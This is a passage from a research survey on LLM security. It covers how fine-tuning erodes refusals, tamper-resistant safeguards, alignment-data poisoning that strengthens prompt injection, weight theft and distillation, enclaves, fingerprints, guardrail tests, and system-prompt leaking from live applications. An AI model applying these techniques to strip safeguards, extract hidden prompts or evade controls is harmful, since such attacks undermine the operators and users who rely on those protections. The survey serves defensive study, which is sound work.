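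To separate the effect of the data from that of fine-tuning itself, Fraser and colleagues kept the questions but replaced the answers with Llama's own. The model ended up much less harmful than after training on the human-written answers. With Dolly's questions, it was safer than the original model after one pass, though slightly less safe by the end. This suggests that most of the damage comes from new content or a new format.

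The paper describes both models as instruction-tuned, but links to versions without "Instruct" in their names, which Meta and Mistral release before instruction training. If the researchers started from those versions, part of the increase may have come from the models learning to follow instructions rather than from losing safeguards.

The score also doesn't measure how harmful the answers are. On requests for hate speech, fine-tuning on Dolly made Mistral's answers more toxic on average, according to Google's Perspective tool. The toxicity of Llama's answers changed less, even though it complied more often. One Llama answer to a request for insults counted as compliance, although it was only a gloomy remark about the economy.

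### Skill and safety measured together

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that people choose fine-tuning settings to make a model good at a task, so safety tests should use models tuned that way. They trained instruction-tuned versions of two Llama and two Qwen models, mainly on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as school mathematics.

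On these tasks, harmful answers generally increased during the first one or two passes and then decreased. By the end, only the smallest model, Llama 1B, was worse on average than before. The two 8B models were back near their original rates, and Qwen 4B had improved. After mathematics training, the most accurate version of Qwen 4B gave harmful answers to 8.5% of 1,840 unsafe requests, compared with 27.0% for the original.

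Training Qwen 4B on multiple-choice science questions often led it to answer everything with a single letter, including the safety questions. The judge, Llama Guard 3, labelled many of those letters unsafe, which helped make the model appear far more dangerous than before training, with a harmfulness rate of 48.7%. The choice of benchmark could also reverse a result. After mathematics training, Llama 8B looked safer than the original model on SORRY-Bench but less safe on a different set of harmful requests.

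Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safeguards, but it doesn't always. The result depends on the model, the data and the length of training, so a company can't predict it from another company's experience.

### Learning about attacks

The losses were larger and more consistent when the training data included harmful material. In *CyberLLMInstruct* (AISec 2025), ElZemity, Arief and Li fine-tuned seven open models on 54,928 instructions and answers about computer security. The data covers subjects such as malware and phishing, and deliberately includes malicious examples alongside educational ones.

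They measured skill with CyberMetric, a set of security questions. They tested safety with automated attacks based on a list of ten major risks to language-model applications from OWASP, a software security foundation. Scores run from 0 (completely vulnerable) to 1 (fully secure). The table gives results before and after fine-tuning.

| Model | Prompt-injection safety score | Correct on 10,000 security questions (%) |
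|---|---|---|
| Phi 3 Mini 3.8B | 0.88 → 0.40 | 4.8 → 19.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.90 → 0.25 | 74.8 → 88.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.87 → 0.30 | 54.1 → 66.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.92 → 0.35 | 36.0 → 50.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.95 → 0.15 | 71.3 → 88.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.80 → 0.25 | 43.3 → 59.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.85 → 0.20 | 66.1 → 74.8 |

Every model became less safe in all ten risk categories. The random variation that Fraser and colleagues found is a reason to ignore small differences between models, but it can't plausibly explain a fall from 0.95 to 0.15.

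ElZemity and colleagues call this a trade-off between performance and safety. The training changed both, but the figures don't show that greater skill causes the loss of safety. Llama 2 70B gained the least skill and lost 0.65 on prompt injection, while Gemma gained almost twice as much and lost 0.55. The researchers also acknowledge they can't tell how much of the damage came from the malicious examples. A comparison run on only the harmless part of the data would have helped. Phi's gain in skill is doubtful too. Its initial score of 4.8% on CyberMetric, a multiple-choice test, is well below chance, probably because many of its answers were in a form the scoring system couldn't use.

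An attacker can also interfere with safety training. In *Enhancing Prompt Injection Attacks to LLMs via Poisoning Alignment*, Shao, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that tampering with a small part of the alignment data raised the success rate of injections against Llama 3 8B by an average of 33 percentage points, while the model's scores on standard benchmarks stayed about the same.

### Keeping safeguards through fine-tuning

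Alexandra Dmitrienko of the University of Duisburg-Essen gave a keynote on this fragility at AISec 2026. According to the abstract, the talk covered how manipulating a model's safety-critical components can undermine its safeguards, and recent approaches that strengthen alignment by addressing this fragility. The abstract does not name specific methods.

SafeLoRA, which Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested, is one attempt to protect the weights involved in safety. It builds on LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights W and learns a small correction ΔW, so that the new model uses W + ΔW. SafeLoRA also needs the weights of the model from before its instruction and safety training. The difference

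V = W(after safety training) − W(before)

gives the directions in which that training moved the model. SafeLoRA projects ΔW onto those directions, which means keeping only the part of the correction that lies along them. If the projected correction differs too much from the original one, SafeLoRA uses the projected version. This requires no extra data or training.

The table shows results for two models on mathematics and science questions. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy on the task, then the percentage of unsafe requests that got a harmful answer. The researchers tried several settings for SafeLoRA and reported the safest and the most accurate versions.

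| Model and task | Original | LoRA | SafeLoRA, safest | SafeLoRA, most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, mathematics | 45.9 / 5.1 | 68.5 / 6.9 | 49.7 / 2.5 | 67.8 / 3.2 |
| Llama 8B, science | 48.1 / 5.1 | 74.1 / 3.6 | 67.7 / 3.3 | 69.9 / 6.7 |
| Qwen 8B, mathematics | 44.4 / 6.8 | 76.8 / 7.0 | 71.0 / 5.1 | 81.6 / 5.9 |
| Qwen 8B, science | 23.7 / 6.8 | 77.7 / 5.7 | 67.8 / 6.6 | 75.9 / 9.7 |

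For Llama on mathematics, the most accurate SafeLoRA version more than halved the rate of harmful answers and lost less than one point of accuracy. The safest version lost most of what the model had learned. For Qwen on science, both versions were less accurate and less safe than ordinary LoRA. A company would have to test SafeLoRA on its own model and task before relying on it.

SafeLoRA also works only if whoever fine-tunes the model applies it. A provider can require it when customers fine-tune through its own service, but not after releasing the weights. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out in *TamperBench* that any protection for a downloadable model has to be in the model before release.

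### Locks against use without permission

Model locks are meant to work without the user's cooperation. The 2025 *Lock-LLM* workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, covered measures against learning from a model's outputs, fine-tuning it, compressing it, editing its knowledge and using it without authorisation. Measures against unauthorised use include fingerprints, which identify a copy and prove who owns the model but don't stop the copy from running.

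An early kind of access lock was the password-locked model, which shows certain abilities only when the prompt contains a secret password. *Locket* (2025) describes a commercial version, in which customers pay to unlock individual features of a chatbot. When a user logs in, the provider locks features by attaching adapters, which are small sets of added weights. In tests on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, attaching an adapter took about a second and didn't slow the answers. Each adapter was less than 2% of the model's size. The method also worked on a 70B model, though with some interference between features.

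The paper reports that no earlier method, including password locks, met all of its requirements, but the paper presents a competing method. The results for Locket also come from its own developers, and outside tests could be less favourable. The design suits a service in which the provider runs the model and decides which weights each customer uses. A lock on a downloaded model is harder to build because it has to work on a computer the attacker controls.

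### Locks against retraining

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to build such a lock. Their method, TAR, starts with a model that has an ordinary safeguard and then repeats three steps:

1. Simulate an attacker by fine-tuning a copy of the model.
2. Measure how well the safeguard still works in that copy.
3. Adjust the original model so that its safeguard would survive the attack better, while preserving its ordinary abilities.

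In symbols, training looks for the weights θ that minimise

λ₁ × average over attacks a of L_safe(a(θ)) + λ₂ × L_useful(θ)

Here a(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack a. L_safe is high if the attack has removed the safeguard, L_useful is high if the model has lost ordinary abilities, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between them. TAR trains the safeguard to keep working at a(θ), after someone has changed the weights, while ordinary safety training only trains it to work at θ, the weights the developer releases.

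The choice of L_safe made a large difference. When the researchers tried to maximize the attacker's training error, the model learned to disrupt the first few steps of the attack, after which the attacker recovered. For safeguards that restrict dangerous knowledge, it worked better to train the model to spread its probability over many possible next tokens after an attack. This eventually obstructed the simulated attacker at every step.

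Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR as a way to preserve a model's refusals and, separately, to stop a model from answering expert questions in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, which stand in for knowledge about weapons. They used up to 26 attacks, many of which were not used in training, and reported resistance to hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. They assumed that an attacker wouldn't use a large share of the computing power needed for pretraining, since anyone with that much could train an unprotected model instead.

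TAR did not hold up well in later tests. Hossain and colleagues tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open models and searched for the most damaging settings for each kind. Five of the models had added defences, including TAR, and the researchers used the weights that the defences' developers had released. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly the model complied. A result counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, because a badly damaged model may agree to a harmful request without being able to help.

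Every model, with or without a defence, scored above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering. These scores are worst cases from many attempts, but an attacker with a copy of the weights can also try many times and keep the best result. The test measured refusals, so it is weaker evidence about TAR's other use, restricting dangerous knowledge.

Hossain and colleagues also cite a review by Casper and others of research on such locks. Papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but tests by outside researchers support only several hundred, which is consistent with the more modest claim for TAR. A lock that lasts several hundred steps could fail during an ordinary fine-tuning run. Fraser and colleagues, for example, took about 1,140 steps to make five passes through 14,624 harmless examples, processing 64 examples per step.

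*Deep Ignorance* (2025) proposes filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data. An attacker would then have to teach the model that material, which should be harder than removing a refusal. Filtering can't replace refusals for requests that need only general skills, such as writing a threatening letter.

### Locks against learning from a model's answers

Training one model on another's answers is called distillation. *DistilLock* (2025) deals with the case where a company puts its model on a customer's device so that the customer can distil a personal version. The company's model runs in a protected part of the hardware, which passes only disguised weights to the faster, unprotected processors. The paper reports that this prevents unauthorised distillation and theft of the model while keeping the computation efficient.

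*AlignDP*, a paper from the Lock-LLM workshop, limits what someone can learn from data by hiding rare items and adding random noise to common ones. To see how noise can protect single records without destroying the overall pattern, suppose a program flips each yes-or-no record with probability 0.25. If the true share of "yes" is p, the expected share after flipping is

0.75p + 0.25(1 − p) = 0.25 + 0.5p

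Someone with many records can work out p from this but can't be sure of any single record. The paper gives proofs about parts of the method, but it tests the method only in a toy simulation. There, the rare categories stayed hidden and the estimates for the common ones had small errors. This is very weak evidence that the method would protect a working language model.

The basic difficulty with locks of this kind is that an answer useful to a customer is also useful as a training example. Noise that makes the answer worse for training a copy of the model may also make it worse for the customer.

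### Lock-in as dependence on a supplier

"Lock-in" usually has a commercial meaning, in which a customer depends on one supplier and would find it costly to leave. The Lock-LLM announcement from NeurIPS doesn't use the word. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) uses it to describe customers who build on a hosted model, pay usage fees and leave the provider in control of the model's upgrades, behaviour and access. The paper adds that this arrangement helps start-ups, which can use advanced models without training their own.

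This dependence extends to safeguards. Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service, and the fine-tuned model was on average less harmful than the original. OpenAI's log showed that the company had checked the new model against its usage policies before making it available. This is good for customers, but the researchers couldn't tell how much harm the fine-tuning had done before OpenAI's protections made up for it. When the fine-tuned model complied with a request for hate speech, some of its answers were more toxic than the original's.

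Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty*, an opinion piece from a security company's research group, argues that organisations should control their own safeguards. It warns that a model may start refusing a security team's legitimate work after the supplier changes a policy. It recommends keeping a fallback model or using one that doesn't refuse.

Leaving a supplier may be easier than companies expect. *Porting an LLM based Application from ChatGPT to an On-Premise Environment* (2025) describes a team that moved an application to a model on its own computers. The team had worried most about training, but it was easier than expected because suitable models and tools were widely available. The new system was less powerful than the old one. This is a single case, and the result could differ for an application that needs the strongest models.

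A company that makes this move gains control over its safeguards but also has to maintain them. If it fine-tunes the new model, it has to run its own safety checks. Fraser and colleagues recommend repeating these checks and covering every generation setting that users can change.

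## How are model weights stolen, copied and protected?

The filters and account checks used to block misuse run on the companies' own computers, so they don't apply to anyone who has taken a copy of the weights. Anyone with a copy can also fine-tune it to remove the refusals, which Hossain and colleagues largely managed with every open model they tried.

A copy of a model also helps an attacker attack the original, because it gives white-box access. *Efficient Model Extraction via Boundary Sampling* (Biton Dor and Mirsky, 2024) gives the example of a face-recognition system used to verify identity. An attacker with a copy can find a slight change to a photograph that makes the system accept the wrong person, then use that photograph on the real system. White-box access helps against language models as well, and the optimised injections that worked best against DefensiveTokens relied on it.

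Theft of weights is also permanent. A company can't switch off a copy of its model on someone else's computer the way it can cancel a stolen password.

An attacker can get a copy, or something close to one, in several ways:

- Taking the files: an intruder breaks into the developer's network, or an employee copies the weights. The attacker then has the exact model.
- Querying the model: the attacker trains another model on its answers. The new model has different weights and may imitate only some of the original's abilities.
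- Measuring the hardware: a computer's power use, electromagnetic radiation and sound vary with the calculations it performs. Someone close enough may learn the model's design from them, and in some cases its weights.

### Copying a model through its answers

Biton Dor and Mirsky studied which pictures to send to an image classifier in order to copy it, and their paper won the best paper award at the *17th ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security* (AISec 2024). An image classifier gives each picture one label from a fixed list and a confidence score for every label. If the two highest scores are nearly equal, the picture is close to a decision boundary, where the classifier's answer changes. Many earlier methods trained the copy on pictures the target classified with high confidence, which does not determine exactly where the boundaries are. Biton Dor and Mirsky searched for pictures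 the target classified with low confidence and trained their copy on those.

| Pictures | Original's accuracy (%) | Copy's accuracy (%) | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 93.1 | 86.3 | 620,000 |
| Animals and vehicles | 82.5 | 74.6 | 820,000 |
| Ten species of monkey | 90.0 | 73.5 | 1,410,000 |

The most accurate competing method needed 86 million to 604 million queries and still produced worse copies. The new copies were also more useful for attacking the originals. Altered pictures designed using a new copy fooled the original 82% of the time on average, compared with 60% for the closest competing method. The copies were less accurate for three other designs of target network, getting 55% to 63% of pictures right while the originals got 77% to 83%.

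This method doesn't carry over directly to language models, although the general idea of training a copy on the target's answers does. The method starts from random noise and needs the target's confidence in each of ten labels. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step, and a chatbot normally shows users only the text.

Some researchers try to recover a model's weights from its answers. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) studies the hardest version of this problem, in which the attacker sees only the chosen label, without confidence scores. It reports that an earlier method had worked on a trained network only with white-box access, and that a later black-box demonstration used an artificial network built to make the task easier. It was therefore still unknown how practical that method would be on real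 deep networks. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered one layer from each of two small OpenAI models through the company's public service, but nobody has publicly shown that queries alone can recover all the weights of a leading language model.

### Distillation and the dispute between the US and China

The practical way to copy a language model is distillation, which means training another model on its answers. The copy has its own weights, and the developer who trains it controls them completely. The copy can learn the original's skill at mathematics or programming if the questions cover those subjects, but it doesn't have to learn the refusals, because the developer chooses which answers to train on. The original model's provider may find this hard to detect, since each question can look like one from an ordinary customer.

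On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (*US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*, The Next Web, September 2026). Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competitors.

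*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (Reuters, November 2026) reports that Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. In the article, an unnamed US official said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Settling this would require comparing models trained with and without answers from American models, and no such comparison is public.

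Even on the American account, this differs from stealing weights. A distilled model may come close to the original on many tasks, but its developer doesn't have the original, and attacks prepared on the distilled copy may fail against the original.

### What a computer's sounds and radiation reveal

In *Music to My Ears*, presented at AISec 2024, Arefin and Serwadda also tested whether a microphone could help an attacker copy a model. They recorded graphics processors (GPUs) running image-recognition networks and trained classifiers to identify a network's architecture (the arrangement of its layers) from the sound. This doesn't reveal the weights, but a competitor who knows the architecture can save work when building a similar network.

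They used a desktop computer and a small single-board computer, and set three tasks. The table shows the best accuracy on each task and, in brackets, the accuracy of random guessing, both as percentages.

| Task | Desktop | Single-board computer |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise a standard network heard in training | 85.5 (10) | 96.4 (14) |
| Name the family of a variant not heard in training | 42.1 (11) | 37.0 (14) |
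| Recognise an exact variant heard in training | 68.8 (4) | 85.6 (6) |

These figures are probably too high, because they are the best results from several classifiers and sets of pictures. For some classifiers, the researchers also chose the settings that scored best on the test recordings.

The conditions also favoured the attacker. The microphone was 10 cm from the desktop computer, with the side panel off, the fan at a fixed speed and no other user programs running. The classifier that scored 85.5% at 10 cm scored 63.5% at 60 cm and 49% at 120 cm. Arefin and Serwadda were considering an attacker who owns the device, such as a customer whose car contains a proprietary network. We can infer little from their results about a language model in a guarded data centre, where many processors run side by side.

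Electromagnetic radiation can reveal more about a model than sound can. Arefin and Serwadda cite a 2019 study by Batina and colleagues that recovered both the weights and the architecture of small networks on microcontrollers, the simple chips inside appliances. *Kraken* (2026) notes that researchers have also extracted weights from networks on GPUs by measuring radiation very close to the chip. It extends this work to language models and to measurements from further away. An attacker has to get equipment near the right processor, so the risk is greatest for models that companies install on customers' devices.

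### Running a model inside an enclave

A company that runs its model on a cloud provider's computers or a customer's device must protect the weights from whoever controls the machine. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is an area that a processor isolates from everything else on the computer. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) explains that even the operating system can't read or alter what is inside, and that the hardware encrypts the memory in case someone taps the wires. The processor can sign a statement identifying the program in the enclave, which is called remote attestation. The model's owner can check this statement before sending the key that decrypts the weights.

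Enclaves were originally a feature of ordinary processors, which run neural networks much more slowly than GPUs. Developers therefore had to choose between running a model slowly inside the enclave and running it fast on a GPU, where an attacker might be able to read it. *GhosTEE* (Aprodu, Meyer zum Felde and colleagues, AISec 2025) presents a method intended to ease this trade-off. The enclave disguises the weights in the layers the developer chooses to protect, sends the heavy multiplications to the GPU and removes the disguise from the results.

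A simplified example shows why this is difficult. Suppose a layer multiplies its weights W by an input x. The enclave could add random numbers R to the weights and have the GPU calculate (W + R)x, then recover the true answer:

(W + R)x − Rx = Wx

The GPU never receives W. But the enclave has to calculate Rx itself, so the method saves time only if R has a simple structure, and a simple R is easier for an attacker to guess. Rounding can also erase small weights. A 32-bit number holds about seven significant digits, so adding 10,000,000 to a weight of 0.12 and then subtracting it gives 0. Aprodu and colleagues prove that their own masking method is numerically stable, meaning that such errors stay small, and report that it was the most stable of the methods they compared that don't have to store extra matrices.

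GhosTEE's masking made some calculations faster, mainly deep convolutions (layers that scan an image for patterns) and fully connected layers processing many inputs at once. Its guidelines on which layers to protect were designed for image networks. In *Improving the Security Guarantees of Trained Machine Learning Models*, the thesis behind GhosTEE, Aprodu (2024) used two families of image classifiers and an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds its input. The results therefore don't show how much GhosTEE would slow down a language model.

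Protecting only some layers gives incomplete security, according to *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026). Frequent exchanges between the enclave and the GPU can also slow a model by orders of magnitude, according to *Amulet* (2025). Amulet disguises the whole model in advance, including the attention layers that language models use, so that each request needs only two exchanges.

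Some newer GPUs have their own enclaves, which removes much of the problem GhosTEE addresses. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) measured how much this slows language models on NVIDIA's H100 and H200 chips. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, the slowdown is under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and close to zero for one with 70 billion. Most of the extra time is spent encrypting data moving between the main processor and the GPU. A larger model does more calculation for each piece of data it receives, so encryption takes up a smaller share of the total time.

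Using enclaves to protect weights causes little slowdown when a company serves customers, but much more when it trains a model across several GPUs, because the GPUs constantly exchange results. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* found that each training step took about eight times as long on average with enclaves. GhosTEE and Amulet are still relevant to devices whose GPUs have no enclave.

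An enclave protects weights only while they are inside it. It doesn't protect a backup on an ordinary server or stop an employee with authorized access to the key from copying the weights. It also doesn't prevent distillation, since the answers have to leave the enclave to reach the customer.

### Proving that a copy is yours

A company that suspects a competitor of running its stolen model needs evidence, but usually can't inspect the competitor's weights. *UTF* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2024), a paper at LLMSEC 2025, proposes planting a secret response in the model, which the company can later check for by asking a question. The name stands for "Under-trained Tokens as Fingerprints", after the tokens in a model's vocabulary that rarely appeared in its training data. The model has learned little about these tokens, so it can learn something new about them without disturbing its other abilities.

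1. The developer finds these tokens by comparing the model's internal numbers for every token with those for tokens it knows the model never used.
2. It picks 11 to 15 of them at random as a secret input x, and five more as the answer y.
3. It fine-tunes the model M until M(x) = y.
4. Later, it sends x to a suspect model M′. If M′(x) = y, the suspect probably derives from the marked model.

An unmarked model would be very unlikely to produce a specific sequence of five rare tokens by chance. The developer would still need a dated record of the prompt and answer, because anyone can type gibberish into someone else's model and later claim to have planted the response.

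The researchers marked four open models with about 7 billion parameters each: Llama 2, Vicuna, AmberChat and Gemma. All four learned the response in 6 to 26 minutes, and their scores on two standard tests hardly changed. When the researchers used tokens from the whole vocabulary instead of rare ones, Vicuna and Gemma didn't learn the response. Llama 2 learned it, but also gave it for 93% of random strings.

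They then fine-tuned the marked Llama separately on four datasets: mathematics problems, general instructions, chatbot conversations and multilingual text. The fingerprint survived all four times. The paper reports this as 100%, but with only one secret pair, each score could only be 0% or 100%. The researchers also report that the fingerprint survived in Vicuna and AmberChat, but give no result for Gemma. The fingerprint probably survives because ordinary training data almost never contains the rare tokens, so nothing overwrites the response.

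The fingerprint is harder to protect from a thief who wants to remove it. Cai, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knows the method could search for x. They sent each marked model 500 random strings of about the right length. Llama gave the planted answer to 28 of them (5.6%), while AmberChat and Gemma never gave it. At Llama's rate, 40 independent guesses would have about a 90% chance of revealing the answer (1 − 0.944⁴⁰), and the thief could then train the model to stop giving it. A thief could also block all inputs made of rare tokens, which ordinary customers have no reason to send.

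Fingerprints of this kind help identify stolen weights but probably not distilled copies. A competitor who trains a new model on the original's answers to ordinary questions would never ask the secret question, so the new model would not learn the secret response.

### Security standards and the incidents of October 2026

Workshop papers on model theft mostly study queries and hardware. The companies' own security standards are more concerned with networks, employees and files. Much of the vocabulary comes from RAND, a US research organisation. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues describe 38 ways to attack weights and define five security levels by the strongest attacker each should stop:

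- Level 1: amateurs.
- Level 2: professionals looking for easy targets.
- Level 3: criminal gangs and insiders.
- Level 4: routine operations by the most capable state agencies.
- Level 5: those agencies' top-priority operations.

RAND recommended keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access and using enclaves. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* refers to RAND's security levels in recommending how well to protect models with particular dangerous abilities.

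Anthropic uses its own scale, and *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state. For example, two people have to approve access to the weights, and the company limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. This limit works because weights are large. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so at one gigabyte an hour a thief would need almost six days to copy it, which gives the company time to notice. The limit hardly affects customers, because they receive only text.

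Two incidents made public in October 2026 involved more ordinary methods than those in the workshop papers. On 9 October, police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested...* (October 2026). The engineer has pleaded not guilty, the Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November.

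In the other incident, researchers at Cathedral, a security start-up, said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages (*AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems...*, eSecurity Planet, October 2026). Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no weights, source code or conversations. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

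The companies themselves say that no weights were taken. This is plausible because companies don't keep weights in conference rooms or payroll systems. For the same reason, neither incident tested the controls around the weights. Both incidents are closer to the insider and network threats that concern RAND than to attacks using microphones beside a GPU. Neither an enclave nor a fingerprint would have prevented them.

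## What has gone wrong in deployed systems, and would guardrails have stopped it?

Most of the evidence so far comes from tests in which researchers chose both the attack and the target. These tests show what an attacker could do, but not how often anyone tries. Incident reports, vulnerability databases and scans of live systems give some idea of how often people try, but each misses some kinds of attack.

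### Sixty-eight public failures

*RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an LLMSEC paper, reviewed more than 700 AI incidents reported in the AI Incident Database, a public archive, and on social media and major news sites. It included only cases where a chatbot or similar text application was involved, credible evidence showed what the system had written, and the failure could harm the organisation running it. Sixty-eight conversations met these conditions.

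The conditions exclude failures that a company fixed quietly. They probably also exclude most indirect injections, because a victim like Maria in the earlier e-mail example sees nothing unusual to report.

Le Jeune and colleagues attribute 76% of the 68 failures to flaws in the model, 15% to intentional abuse and 9% to technical faults, so only about ten were attacks. The most common failure, in more than a third of the cases, was a chatbot stating something false. For example, when a user asked Meta's BlenderBot who is a terrorist, it named a Dutch politician.

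The paper classifies harm from the point of view of the organisation running the system, and counts only the most serious harm in each case. That harm was damage to reputation in 87% of cases, legal liability in about 10%, and financial loss in only two cases. One of the two was a factual error by Google's Bard in a promotional video, which contributed to a $100 billion fall in the market value of Google's parent company. Reputational damage probably dominates partly because the paper includes only public cases. Most organisations changed nothing afterwards, while 19% patched the system and 12% shut it down.

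The category closest to prompt injection is "operational disruption", in which a user gets a chatbot to break its guidelines, for example by promising free products. It accounted for about 10% of cases but had medium or serious consequences more often than other common failures, such as chatbots losing track of the conversation. With so few cases, this difference is only suggestive.

### How many of the failures would a filter have caught?

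Le Jeune and colleagues ran the 68 conversations through ten moderation systems, some with a separate injection detector switched on. They also rewrote the chatbot's side of each conversation so that the chatbot behaved properly, and counted how many of these safe versions each system flagged. For comparison, they gave the same conversations to three general-purpose language models. All the figures in the table are out of 68.

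| System | Failures flagged | Safe versions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | 52 | 35 |
| LangChain evaluator | 47 | 8 |
| Lakera | 38 | 33 |
| Granite Guardian | 34 | 17 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 | 1 |
| Llama Guard with PromptGuard | 29 | 12 |
| Mistral Moderation | 29 | 19 |
| ShieldGemma | 24 | 12 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 8 | 0 |
| Perspective | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 61 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 3 |
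| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51 | 2 |

The paper's own "false positive rate" divides false alarms by all alarms, which makes some systems look better than they were. For instance, the paper reports a rate of 40% for LLM Guard, which flagged 51% of the safe conversations.

Six of the ten moderation systems caught fewer than half of the failures, and the one that caught the most would have been unusable without a lot of adjustment. Azure's filter did best among those with almost no false alarms, but it missed 35 of the 68 failures. Most of these products look for hateful, violent or sexual content, or for attacks. Such a filter can't detect an invented discount unless someone gives it the company's real prices. Many also examine one message at a time, so they miss problems that develop over a conversation.

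The general-purpose models did much better, but the test favoured them. They received the whole conversation at once, along with RealHarm's own list of hazards. Their training data may also have included reports of some of the incidents, since all were public and one, Microsoft's Tay, dates from 2016. The scoring was also lenient towards filters that can't process a whole conversation. On the original conversations, such a filter got credit for flagging any message, including the user's, but on the safe versions only flags on the chatbot's messages counted against it.

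These totals mix attacks with ordinary mistakes, so they don't show how many of the ten or so cases of abuse a filter would have stopped. The paper advises against treating such a small collection as a quantitative benchmark. The collection does show that a company with a decent guardrail can still be exposed to most embarrassing incidents, because most of them aren't attacks.

### AI flaws in the public register

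Software companies and researchers record security flaws in a public register called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which gives each flaw a number. In the AISec paper *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri and colleagues (2025) used AI agents to sort about 128,000 entries from 2021 to 2025, with one agent checking another's classification.

About 1.57% of the entries, or roughly 2,000, concerned AI. Two-thirds of those were conventional flaws in the software that AI products depend on. About 670, or 0.52% of all entries, involved attacks on AI systems themselves. This category covers more than language models, so prompt injections and jailbreaks can account for only part of it. Such entries have become more common since 2024.

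The count depends heavily on what qualifies as an AI flaw. Trend Micro's *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* counts 2,130 for 2025, more than Maugeri and colleagues found in the whole period they studied.

The register also excludes many flaws by design. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that adversarial prompts resemble vulnerabilities but don't fit the CVE definition, which requires a weakness in a product. On that view, a jailbreak wouldn't get an entry, however serious it was. Other flaws may never be reported to anyone who could register them. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined 264 AI vendors and found that 64% had a channel for reporting vulnerabilities, but only 18% explicitly recognised AI vulnerabilities.

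A flaw can be listed in the register without anyone having exploited it. Expel, a security company, found evidence of exploitation for 4.2% of the more than 1,250 AI-related entries it tracks. The register is a poor measure of how often attacks happen, since its count could be too high or too low.

### Most applications reveal their system prompts

Researchers can also test live products. In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested 200 applications on each of six platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe and ByteDance's Coze. They tried to get each application to reveal its system prompt by sending it queries that were already public, ten times each.

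Outsiders usually can't compare a leaked prompt with the original. The researchers asked developers to confirm leaks where they could. Otherwise, they counted a leak if at least seven of the ten answers had consistent content and two researchers independently agreed. A model that invented the same plausible prompt every time would pass this check, so the count may be slightly too high.

By this standard, 1,064 of the 1,200 applications (89%) leaked, with rates on individual platforms ranging from 81% to 93.5%. About 52% of the leaking applications had instructions not to reveal the prompt, so such instructions often fail. They may still prevent some leaks, but nobody knows how many of the 136 applications that didn't leak had similar instructions, because their prompts are still secret.

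Most of the leaked information was not very sensitive. Every leaked prompt revealed how the application worked, which would help a competitor copy it, but only 4.7% exposed private documents, 2.9% the developer's personal details and 1.6% secrets such as access keys. One popular travel planner's prompt contained the key to a paid map service. All six platforms acknowledged the researchers' reports, and Alibaba and Baidu rated the problem a medium-severity vulnerability.

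Yang and colleagues also describe two disclosed product flaws with higher stakes. In the coding agent Windsurf, an attacker could use a leaked prompt to misuse a poorly protected tool and obtain configuration files. In an e-mail assistant, an attacker could expose the system prompt and bypass the controls on what the assistant was allowed to do. That flaw has a CVE entry from 2024. The disclosures show what an attacker could do but are not evidence that any customer lost data.

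Guardrails help somewhat here. Yang and colleagues compared seven defences in a separate benchmark built from real system prompts. Extra instructions kept the applications useful but resisted attacks weakly. Checking the output for leaked text protected them better but made them less useful, as did replacing the written prompt with trained vectors. The researchers' own method adds trained vectors after the defensive instruction, much as DefensiveTokens adds them before the input. They report that it protects about as well as the best existing defences and leaves applications over 33% more useful on average.

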